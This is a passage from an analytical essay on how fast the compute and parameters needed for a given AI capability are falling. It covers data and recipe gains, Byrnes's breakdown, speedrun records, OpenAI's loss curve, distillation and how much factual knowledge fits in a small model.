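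Researchers ran a version of that test in 2026, for pretraining only. They took one published recipe (a model design and training method) for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with the open model OLMo-2. They combined these recipes with seven public collections of text. The earliest, OpenWebText, consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, consists of text that a trained program picked out as likely to improve a model. Training runs ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest would take one H100 about three hours at top speed.

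Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and switching to the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. That is hard to reconcile with the individual figures, because most of the variation in test scores came from separate effects of recipe and data. The 15-fold figure is the better guide to what a small developer gained over those six years.

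The split between data and recipe could differ on other tests and for larger models. A collection called The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly use ordinary English prose. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on programming tests. Small models have little spare capacity, so they benefit from carefully selected data, whereas a large model may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Many recipe changes were also meant to stop large runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and these don't help a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

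Evidence from somewhat larger runs suggests smaller differences between datasets. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. One carefully selected dataset gave a tenfold gain, according to its creators. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data in their own experiments. They measured loss on a fixed kind of text, which is weak evidence of how much performance on useful tasks improves with better data.

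Good data lowers the compute needed by anyone who has it, including a group that must keep its runs small. Much of it is public, and copying it takes almost no compute. But most of the collections in the 2026 experiment were selected from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by selecting from a fixed stock. Creating new data may take a lot of compute, especially if a larger model writes it. Data aimed at particular tests or jobs may do little for general ability, so the gains from better data could be a poor guide to the minimum compute needed for a dangerous general AI.

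### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the gains more finely, and thinks the figures of three- or fourfold a year mix several things together:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture-of-experts, better ways of adjusting parameters | Under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
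| Handling longer texts | Designs that need less memory | Probably very important, but not quantified |
| Fitting software to hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, better use of chips | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtered text, outputs of larger models | Important, but not quantified |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images, software tools | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

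The gain of less than tenfold from core methods works out to about 30% a year. Byrnes allows two- or threefold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for a few refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another twofold for tricks they left out. The last factor is a guess, and Byrnes acknowledges having no experience training language models.

Improvements in fitting software to hardware reduce cost and time, but usually not the number of FLOP. They also can't compound forever, since a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. Much of this work just keeps performance from getting worse as companies connect more chips. A reader of Byrnes's essay collected figures showing that large training projects used 30% of their chips' top speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 40% in 2024.

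#### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes checks the breakdown against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs about $73. By Karpathy's estimate, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, nearly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the factor might break down as

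6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core methods) × 2.5 (fitting software to hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit and nanochat from carefully selected educational text, so better data could plausibly have produced a large gain on tests of knowledge. But Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to 600, so the result is consistent with his account without being much of a test of it. Because all of nanochat's code is public, someone could test his account properly by training nanochat with older data or methods.

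The saving in money is also much larger than the saving in compute, because cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the FLOP needed and better use of the chips mostly doesn't either. On Byrnes's figures, only core methods and data count toward the compute saving, which gives 5 × 8 = 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The experiment with yearly recipes and datasets gave nearly the same rate, 1.57-fold a year. At these rates, the compute needed for a fixed capability takes about four to five years to fall tenfold, whereas Ho's best guess for recent models was a tenfold fall in one year.

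Both of the slower rates come from small runs and rather easy tests, and neither includes much of the later training that has improved recent models, so they are poor evidence of how fast the compute needed for an expert-level model is falling. But they suggest that the tenfold rate may not apply to runs small enough to hide.

#### The case against Byrnes

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, knows far more than Byrnes about training leading models, and his estimate is higher. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements, often of around 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally about tenfold. A 2020 paper from his team had put the rate at 1.68-fold a year.

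Byrnes finds this hard to believe, since a fourfold gain every year for seven years compounds to about 16,000-fold. He suspects Amodei of counting some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, uses them less efficiently at first and then fixes the problem, it may record the fix as an algorithmic improvement. But the company is using its chips no more efficiently than it did before the purchase, and the added chips already count as growth in compute.

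A closer reading of Amodei removes some of the disagreement. The fourfold rate was for "today", after a probable speed-up. If the rate had been 1.68-fold a year for five years and fourfold a year for two, the total gain would be only about 200-fold. Amodei also noted that the 2020 figure left out hardware and efficiency, and later treated fourfold as the rate at which costs fall. If a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, as in Byrnes's nanochat calculation, the software part would be closer to threefold. But Byrnes's account still doesn't allow for several tenfold discoveries, and outsiders can't check them because companies keep their best methods secret.

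Byrnes's readers also pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few innovations. One reader listed 15 more from recent Chinese models. Muon, a procedure for adjusting parameters, is on that list and may roughly double efficiency by itself. Gundlach replied that the paper covers progress only up to the first half of 2023 and so excludes later inventions. Byrnes responded to the criticism by raising his own estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10.

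The same reader pointed out that Google DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher reached a given score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute that two public model families needed in 2023. The reader took this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and nobody outside the company can easily tell which.

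Another reader objected to leaving reasoning out of the efficiency figures. If a small model trained to reason can match a much larger one without that training, the training has reduced the compute needed. Byrnes reasonably excludes these gains because he is assessing specific claims about efficiency. But the minimum compute for a dangerous model is the least that any method would need, so any estimate of it has to include gains from reasoning.

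These breakdowns also mostly describe progress up to 2025, before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast. The loss figures alone do not show how much of the acceleration came from larger runs, better methods or more suitable data. If it came mainly from larger runs, it would do little for a group that has to keep its own runs small.

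## Whether the gains level off for a fixed capability

The compute needed for a fixed capability can't keep falling forever, but it could follow several different curves before it stops. Let C(t) be the least compute known to be enough after t years, and C₀ the amount today. The simplest forecast is that it falls by the same factor r every year:

C(t) = C₀ × r^(−t)

If there is a floor F, only the compute above the floor can shrink:

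C(t) = F + (C₀ − F) × r^(−t)

Progress could also follow a staircase, with plateaus that last until someone finds a new method. The table compares the three patterns, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, about the compute V4-Pro took. It assumes a tenfold fall each year, a floor at 10²⁰ FLOP, and a staircase with a hundredfold drop every two years.

| Year | Constant rate (FLOP) | With a floor (FLOP) | Yearly fall with a floor | Staircase (FLOP) |
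|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 1.0001 × 10²⁴ | 9.999-fold | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 10²³ | 1.001 × 10²³ | 9.99-fold | 10²³ |
| 3 | 10²² | 1.01 × 10²² | 9.9-fold | 10²³ |
| 4 | 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.2-fold | 10²¹ |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5.5-fold | 10²¹ |
| 6 | 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.8-fold | 10¹⁹ |

For the first three years, the floor changes the yearly fall by less than 1%. Ho's 80% range for the present rate runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so no existing measurement could detect such a floor. The staircase is easier to recognise with a reading every year, but a line through a few record-setting models would also give it a yearly fall of roughly tenfold.

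A floor would show sooner if ideas ran out gradually. Suppose each year's research closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the floor, measured in orders of magnitude. With five orders to go, the compute needed would fall 10-fold in the first year, 6.3-fold in the second, 4.4-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fifth. Nobody knows whether to expect this gradual slowdown. In either case, F is only the level at which people stop finding improvements, and the minimum compute could be far lower.

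### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contests with a fixed target avoid many of the problems with comparing released models, because everyone uses the same hardware and publishes their method. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips as fast as they can until its loss on a collection of web text reaches 3.28. This loss is equivalent to guessing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, reached the same loss.

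Karpathy's version took the equivalent of 45 minutes. By January 2025 contestants had cut this to three minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July, then fell by 20% over the next three months. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, describes a drop from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, the record as of 28 October 2026.

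| Period | Record at start and end | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 60-fold |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 minutes throughout | none |
| July to October 2025 | about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds | 2.4-fold |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 minutes 20 seconds to 86 seconds | 3-fold |
| March to October 2026 | 86 seconds to 6.7 seconds | 80-fold |

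Overall, the time fell about 400-fold in 29 months, or 12-fold a year. From the first and last records alone, this might look like a steady trend. A floor fitted to the data in mid-2025 would have been close to three minutes, 27 times the record 15 months later. A reader commented under the same post that the contest had seemed saturated after its first fifteenfold improvement but evidently was not.

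#### Smaller gains for more work, and then a jump

Until shortly before the jump, contestants did seem to be running out of ideas. Many early records came from techniques that were already known, and adopting one ready-made software tool brought a 30% speed-up. In early 2025, a contestant could still cut the time by 4.8% by changing one setting from 30 to 15. Brunborg lists 74 improvements between then and the last two records. Half saved 1% or less, and none saved more than 8.1%. Some required new low-level programs for a single step of the calculation.

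The next record made six changes, including adding a table with 84.6 million rows, and cut the time by 41%. Brunborg then used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle. These processors build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time by 83%, more than all the records since January 2025 combined.

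It is debatable whether this counts as the same capability for less compute. On some passages that occur only one to five times in the table's text, including parts of *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 and Brunborg's has 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases, but a model that looks up likely continuations may reach a loss of 3.28 without being as good as GPT-2 at anything else. The minimum compute is the least that any method needs, though, and a dangerous system could use a lookup table too. The record is good evidence that the minimum for a given loss was lower than it seemed, but weaker evidence about the minimum for an ability.

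Time is also an imperfect measure of compute. Many of the records came from doing the same arithmetic faster, for example with 8-bit numbers, and those gains end when the chips are fully used. Still, even with 8-bit arithmetic, eight H100s can do at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 6.7 seconds.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the Gundlach paper on the origins of algorithmic progress, uses the speedrun as a small-scale model of how methods improve. It warns that contestants tune their entries to the test and that the speedrun misses improvements whose benefit depends on scale. The speedrun also leaves out most of the progress in data quality. Patel and Han (2026) found that this progress was the larger source of gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

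A related contest counts training steps instead of seconds, and allows changes only to how training adjusts the parameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, implies a human record of about 2,600 steps, a further 11% lower. This suggests that the floor was not near, even though the agents gained little from that much work.

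### Images, tables and chess

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and contestants race to train a program that labels 94% of the test pictures correctly. Keller Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) nearly halved the previous record time. Later that year Muon, a better method of adjusting parameters, cut the time to about 2.6 seconds. Muon had also set an early record in the NanoGPT speedrun, so one new method can end a plateau in several contests.

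Jordan's method took 3.29 seconds to reach 94% accuracy, 10.4 seconds to reach 95% and 46.3 seconds to reach 96%, so two extra percentage points took about 14 times as long. The compute needed for each level of ability follows its own curve, possibly with its own floor. If the compute needed for an easy target has stopped falling, the compute needed for a harder one may still fall a lot.

New contests tend to start with large gains because nobody has tuned the starting program. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest to train a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. Contestants cut the training time from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, an 81-fold improvement. Such early gains partly reflect an inefficient starting program and are weak evidence of how long progress can continue.

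Older evidence covers longer periods. AlexNet, a program that made neural networks famous in 2012, learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that matching its performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, the rate of 1.68-fold a year that Amodei later cited.

IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), an essay on LessWrong, estimates that the modern program Stockfish could play at the same level on an ordinary PC from 1994. Better software had reduced the computation needed about a hundredfold. The comparison gives only another upper bound on the computation needed to play at that level.

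### Algorithms with a proven floor

For some problems in computer science, researchers know the minimum amount of work any method must do. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, never needs more than 19 million, so no later method could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 3%.

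In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied how common such cases are. They used textbooks and research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family covers the methods for one exactly defined problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. A family can stop improving because it has reached a proven optimum, as sorting did, or because nobody has found anything better.

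Only a proof can distinguish these two cases with certainty. The best known exponent for multiplying matrices had fallen by only 0.005 in the 36 years before OpenAI's breakthrough of October 2026. The floor was much lower, although a forecaster might well have concluded from the slow progress that it was close. It was proved only after the breakthrough.

Training a capable AI differs from most of these problems. It has no exact definition, so researchers can't yet prove an optimum for it, and the first working methods were probably far from optimal. If the comparison with a human lifetime of learning is roughly right, present methods for expert-level models still waste a lot of compute. The share of algorithm families that stopped early is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI training will stop improving. As with those algorithms, though, a long plateau in AI training would be weak evidence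 of a floor.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Contests cover only models that take little compute to train. For the largest models, the main new evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, released in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that AI's abilities come mostly from training ever better predictors of text, so developers should track how well their models predict text.

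The record uses log-perplexity, another name for loss, measured in natural-log units (nats) instead of bits. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague at METR, put the start of the sevenfold acceleration in February 2026, after which the loss fell by 0.156 a year. On their fitted lines, the loss fell more in the nine months after that date than in the three years before.

Steady growth in training compute would not produce this pattern. Under the usual scaling law with α = 0.05, increasing compute fivefold each year cuts the remaining reducible loss by about 8% a year, so the absolute falls should get smaller over time. OpenAI must also have changed either how it trained its models or how it measured them.

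#### Explanations for the break

AI may be speeding up the research itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and tentatively attributed about 80% of the company's current acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But the study covered a different company and measured performance on tasks, so it supports this explanation of OpenAI's loss only indirectly.

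gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of comments on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the ideas it had stored up, and then trained several larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for this, since large runs usually take three or four months and can overlap. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

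Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A backlog would explain both the long flat stretch and the sudden drop. AI assistance could also have contributed, particularly to the most recent models.

Part of the break could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz relays this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord, but doubts that it explains the break. OpenAI admits that the sample of code it tested on is small. It also changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. If a new vocabulary splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even if the model predicts the text equally well. The change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the older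 line too flat. It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the vocabulary again.

Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sets it beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. The heights of the two curves are not directly comparable, because loss depends on the vocabulary and the test text.

#### Why the loss record says little about a floor

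The loss that a company's best model reaches depends on both the size of the training run and the methods used, so it is only indirect evidence of the compute needed for a fixed capability. Suppose a new model reaches a loss that would have taken 30 times as much compute with the old methods. If the company did use 30 times as much, the compute needed for older capabilities has not fallen. If it used the same amount with methods 30 times as efficient, the older capabilities might now take up to 30 times less compute, though the saving may not hold in much smaller runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a version of OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate these cases.

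Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025, while other developers were matching older models with several times less compute each year. A regulator would have been badly wrong to conclude from the flat loss that the compute needed for a given capability had stopped falling.

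The break in 2026 is equally hard to interpret, because broad capability indexes show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, longer reasoning could have kept capability rising while loss was flat, and better pretraining could have driven the gains later.

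Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example in which loss instead understates capability. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text. They also list the "unknown floor" among the difficulties that Pachocki himself names. That floor is the E in the scaling law, not the minimum compute. A model's loss could be close to E even if the compute needed to reach that loss could still fall by many orders of magnitude.

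### What would reveal a floor

If there were a floor, the compute needed would fall by less each year, say ninefold, then fivefold, then twofold, while research effort stayed the same or grew. A few flat months are not enough to show a floor, as the stall in the NanoGPT speedrun demonstrates. The evidence would be much stronger if groups using unrelated methods all got stuck at about the same amount of compute, and if progress stalled on easier targets before harder ones. Progress on the easy targets has not stalled so far, since a single record in October 2026 cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level of loss sixfold.

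Researchers would also have to rule out other reasons for a plateau. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies agreed to a limit on loss, they would keep finding better methods but not use them in their largest runs. Published results would then level off even as the compute needed continued to fall.

For dangerous capabilities, the cleanest test takes too much compute to repeat often. A contestant in the speedrun can try an idea in seconds, while a single attempt at V4-Pro's level takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Even perfect data might give little warning that the floor is near. In the table's example, the compute needed still falls 9.2-fold in the year it reaches 11 times the floor. The next year it falls 5.5-fold, which leaves it at just twice the floor.

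## How much capability fits in a small model

A model's size largely determines who can run it, and useful models have become much smaller. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions for PhD-level experts, on which guessing gives 25%. In 2023 GPT-4, which outsiders think had about 1.8 trillion parameters, got 31%. In May 2025 a model with 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a much larger model, got 61%, according to a table from Epoch AI.

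### How distillation works

Distillation trains a small model, called the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the classic form, both models read the same passage. At each position the teacher gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's loss at each position is

loss = (1 − λ) × [−ln q(y)] + λ × [−Σ p(k) ln q(k)]

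where y is the token that actually comes next in the text, q(k) is the student's probability for token k, and p(k) is the teacher's. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. With λ = 0 this is ordinary pretraining. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the text because each passage in the text has only one continuation. Suppose "heart" should follow "The patient has a history of" 30% of the time. A student trained on raw text would need around 230 examples of the phrase (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03²) to estimate that probability to within about 3 percentage points. The teacher supplies it at once, along with the probabilities of "asthma", "stroke" and every other word. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes just as quickly.

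Reasoning models mostly use a simpler form of distillation. The developer gives the teacher a set of problems, keeps the worked solutions that reach the right answer, and trains the student on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can use the teacher can try it, unless its owner hides the reasoning. The worked solutions can include false starts and checks, which ordinary web pages seldom show. A student could instead learn by reinforcement learning, but it would have to find the solutions itself. If it succeeded once in a thousand attempts, nearly all the compute would go into failed attempts.

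### From DistilBERT to the small models of 2026

DistilBERT, a smaller 2019 version of Google's language model BERT, made distillation well known. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute as training BERT.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to train smaller open models from other companies. Epoch AI's table includes several models of this kind, along with two others for comparison:

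| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | undisclosed | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled from R1 | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% |
| s1-32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 60% |
| s1.1-32B | February 2025 | 33 billion | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B, distilled from a later R1 | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% |

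DeepSeek's paper on R1 also reports that the 32-billion-parameter model scored 55% when trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher model, well below the distilled version.

The two s1 models come from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, who trained Qwen2.5 32B on only 1,000 worked solutions. Training s1-32B took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining Qwen2.5 32B took about 140,000 times as much compute. The solutions probably taught the model to work at length with what it already knew, because 1,000 are too few to teach it much science. The quality of the solutions also mattered, since the score rose when the researchers replaced the original Google model's solutions with R1's solutions to the same problems.

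Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, is now the strongest small model. It has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. It scores 25 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, more than any other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site 智东西. The leading models' scores below come from Artificial Analysis's October update of the index (2026).

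| Model | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | undisclosed | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | not given | 46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | undisclosed | 28 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 25 |
| Ling-3.2-air | 124 billion | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 20 |

A compressed version of Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a single consumer graphics card (凤凰网科技, *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*, 2026). At 20 tokens a second, it needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, roughly one eight-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. It is far weaker than the leading models.

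### Capability density and the densing law

Capability density measures how much ability a model has for its size. It is the size of the reference model that would get the same score, divided by the model's actual size:

density = N(reference) ÷ N(actual)

Suppose that reference models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters score 40, 50 and 60 on some test. A new model with 4 billion parameters that scores 60 has a density of 32 ÷ 4 = 8.

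Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, used this measure to track open models over time. They trained a set of small reference models and fitted one curve from size to loss and another from loss to test scores. Running both curves backwards turns any model's score into the size a reference model would need. They then took the densest model released by each date and fitted

ln(density) = A × t + B

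where t is time, so density doubles every (ln 2)/A. The fit used 29 open base models and gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts. The journal version of 2025 puts it at 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year.

If this continued, in two and a half years a model with 4 billion parameters would match DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. In ten years, fewer than 100 parameters would be enough, which is absurd. Xiao and colleagues expect the law to hold for "a considerable period" but don't say how long.

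The law describes parameter counts and gives little information about training compute. The reference curve assumes a fixed amount of training text, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it for longer. Near the maximum score on a test, where scores bunch together, one extra point can also correspond to a large difference in model size.

#### Which tests, and what the models trained on

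Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately, and that they relied on widely used tests. Developers often train for those tests, which inflates the scores. Epoch AI warns that this is more likely with small open models.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, gives some idea of the size of this effect. Open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on private tests. Hosting faults may explain some of the difference, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and these faults can lower the scores. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12, though the new version also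 tests different skills.

Changing the tests can change a model's score a lot. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, but 20 in the December report, with the same parameters. A growth rate for density calculated from easy public tests is therefore a poor guide to performance on difficult work that developers have not prepared for. The evidence that small models have improved a great deal is still strong, since scores on private tests show the same upward trend with a longer delay.

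### How many facts fit

Some abilities still require as many parameters as they used to. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) contains 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest require naming the research area, and one real piece of work, of a computer scientist whose papers have between 10 and 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot do this reliably.

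Li compared 100 open models released at different times. If the densing law held for facts, accuracy at a given size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero. Li argues that a model can learn a compact general method for reasoning, but has to store every bit of an arbitrary fact, such as the year a university opened.

Li calls this a falsification of the densing law, which is too strong, because Xiao and colleagues mostly measured other abilities. The result does show that the law isn't general. Changes in training data may also explain part of the result. Developers have shifted their data towards mathematics and code, so newer small models may have seen fewer obscure facts, or seen them less often. The measurements of storage capacity are better evidence of a real limit.

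Li cites two of these. Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li) trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) separated what models memorise from what they generalise, and put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this gives

4 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 8 × 10⁹ bits = 1 gigabyte

4 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits = 1.44 × 10¹⁰ bits = 1.8 gigabytes

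Storing the year a university opened takes about 9 bits if it could be any of 500 years. The model must also store which university it is, so 100 bits per fact is more realistic. A model of this size could then hold roughly 80 to 140 million facts if it stored nothing else.

Byrnes's guess of 1 gigabyte for one person's general knowledge would just fit in a small model. The original estimate of 10 gigabytes for a whole brain would need 22 to 40 billion parameters, about the size of Qwen4-35B-A3B, and the later limit of 100 gigabytes would need 220 to 400 billion. Li cites another estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, the public database behind much of Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

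Better methods can't raise these capacities by much. Many models run with 8 bits per parameter, and the 2 to 3.6 bits of facts in each parameter fill a quarter to nearly half of that space, so no design could store more than about four times as much in the same memory. At the densing law's pace, a fourfold gain would take seven months.

Factual knowledge requires memory but little computation. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did. A designer can therefore add knowledge by increasing total parameters, without increasing the computation per token, as long as the hardware has enough memory.

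### What search and longer reasoning can replace

A model doesn't have to store a fact that it can look up. The compressed text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 25 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, and finding a page in it takes almost no computation. Reading the page takes little computation too. Qwen4-35B-A3B does about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP to read 10,000 tokens of search results, which a gaming card at top speed can do in less than a second. Earlier research that Li cites found that lookup succeeds on obscure facts that a model fails to recall from memory.

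Lookup is a weaker substitute for knowledge when a model needs that knowledge to recognize what to look up. An experienced chemist who reads a procedure may notice that two of the ingredients react badly. A model that never learned this has no reason to search for it. It could check every pair of ingredients, but real tasks have too many possible problems to check one by one. Some expert knowledge also can't be looked up because it isn't written down anywhere.

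Longer reasoning is another way to make up for small size. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Four months later, a version trained to reason at length scored 68.9%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning. But the extra text takes compute. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 160 million tokens on the older version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. Writing them took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, as much as V4-Pro would use to write 90 million tokens. A small model that has to write twice as much as a large one may therefore need much less memory without using less compute.

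A model can't work out the year a university opened by reasoning if it never stored that fact. Small differences in accuracy also matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error 90% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 37% of the time. The real difference may be smaller because models can catch some of their own errors, but it could help explain why small models do so much worse on the newest index, which includes many long tasks, than on sets of short questions.

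Nobody has measured how small a network can be and still reason like an expert when it has unlimited access to reference works. The storage limits apply to facts, so they don't settle this question. Li may be right that most of what a small model needs to reason well takes up little space, but the evidence so far comes mainly from tests with short, checkable answers.

### Counting the teacher's compute

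The figure of 3% for DistilBERT leaves out the compute that went into BERT. Anyone who had to train BERT first would have used at least 103% of BERT's compute to get a slightly worse model. In general, the compute for each distilled model is

C = S + R + T/n

where S is the student's own training, R is the compute for running the teacher to produce the lessons, T is the teacher's training, and n is the number of students that share it.

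As an example, take V4-Pro as the teacher and a student with 3 billion active parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens. The student's training takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the teacher's took about 10²⁵. The cost of the lessons depends on the method:

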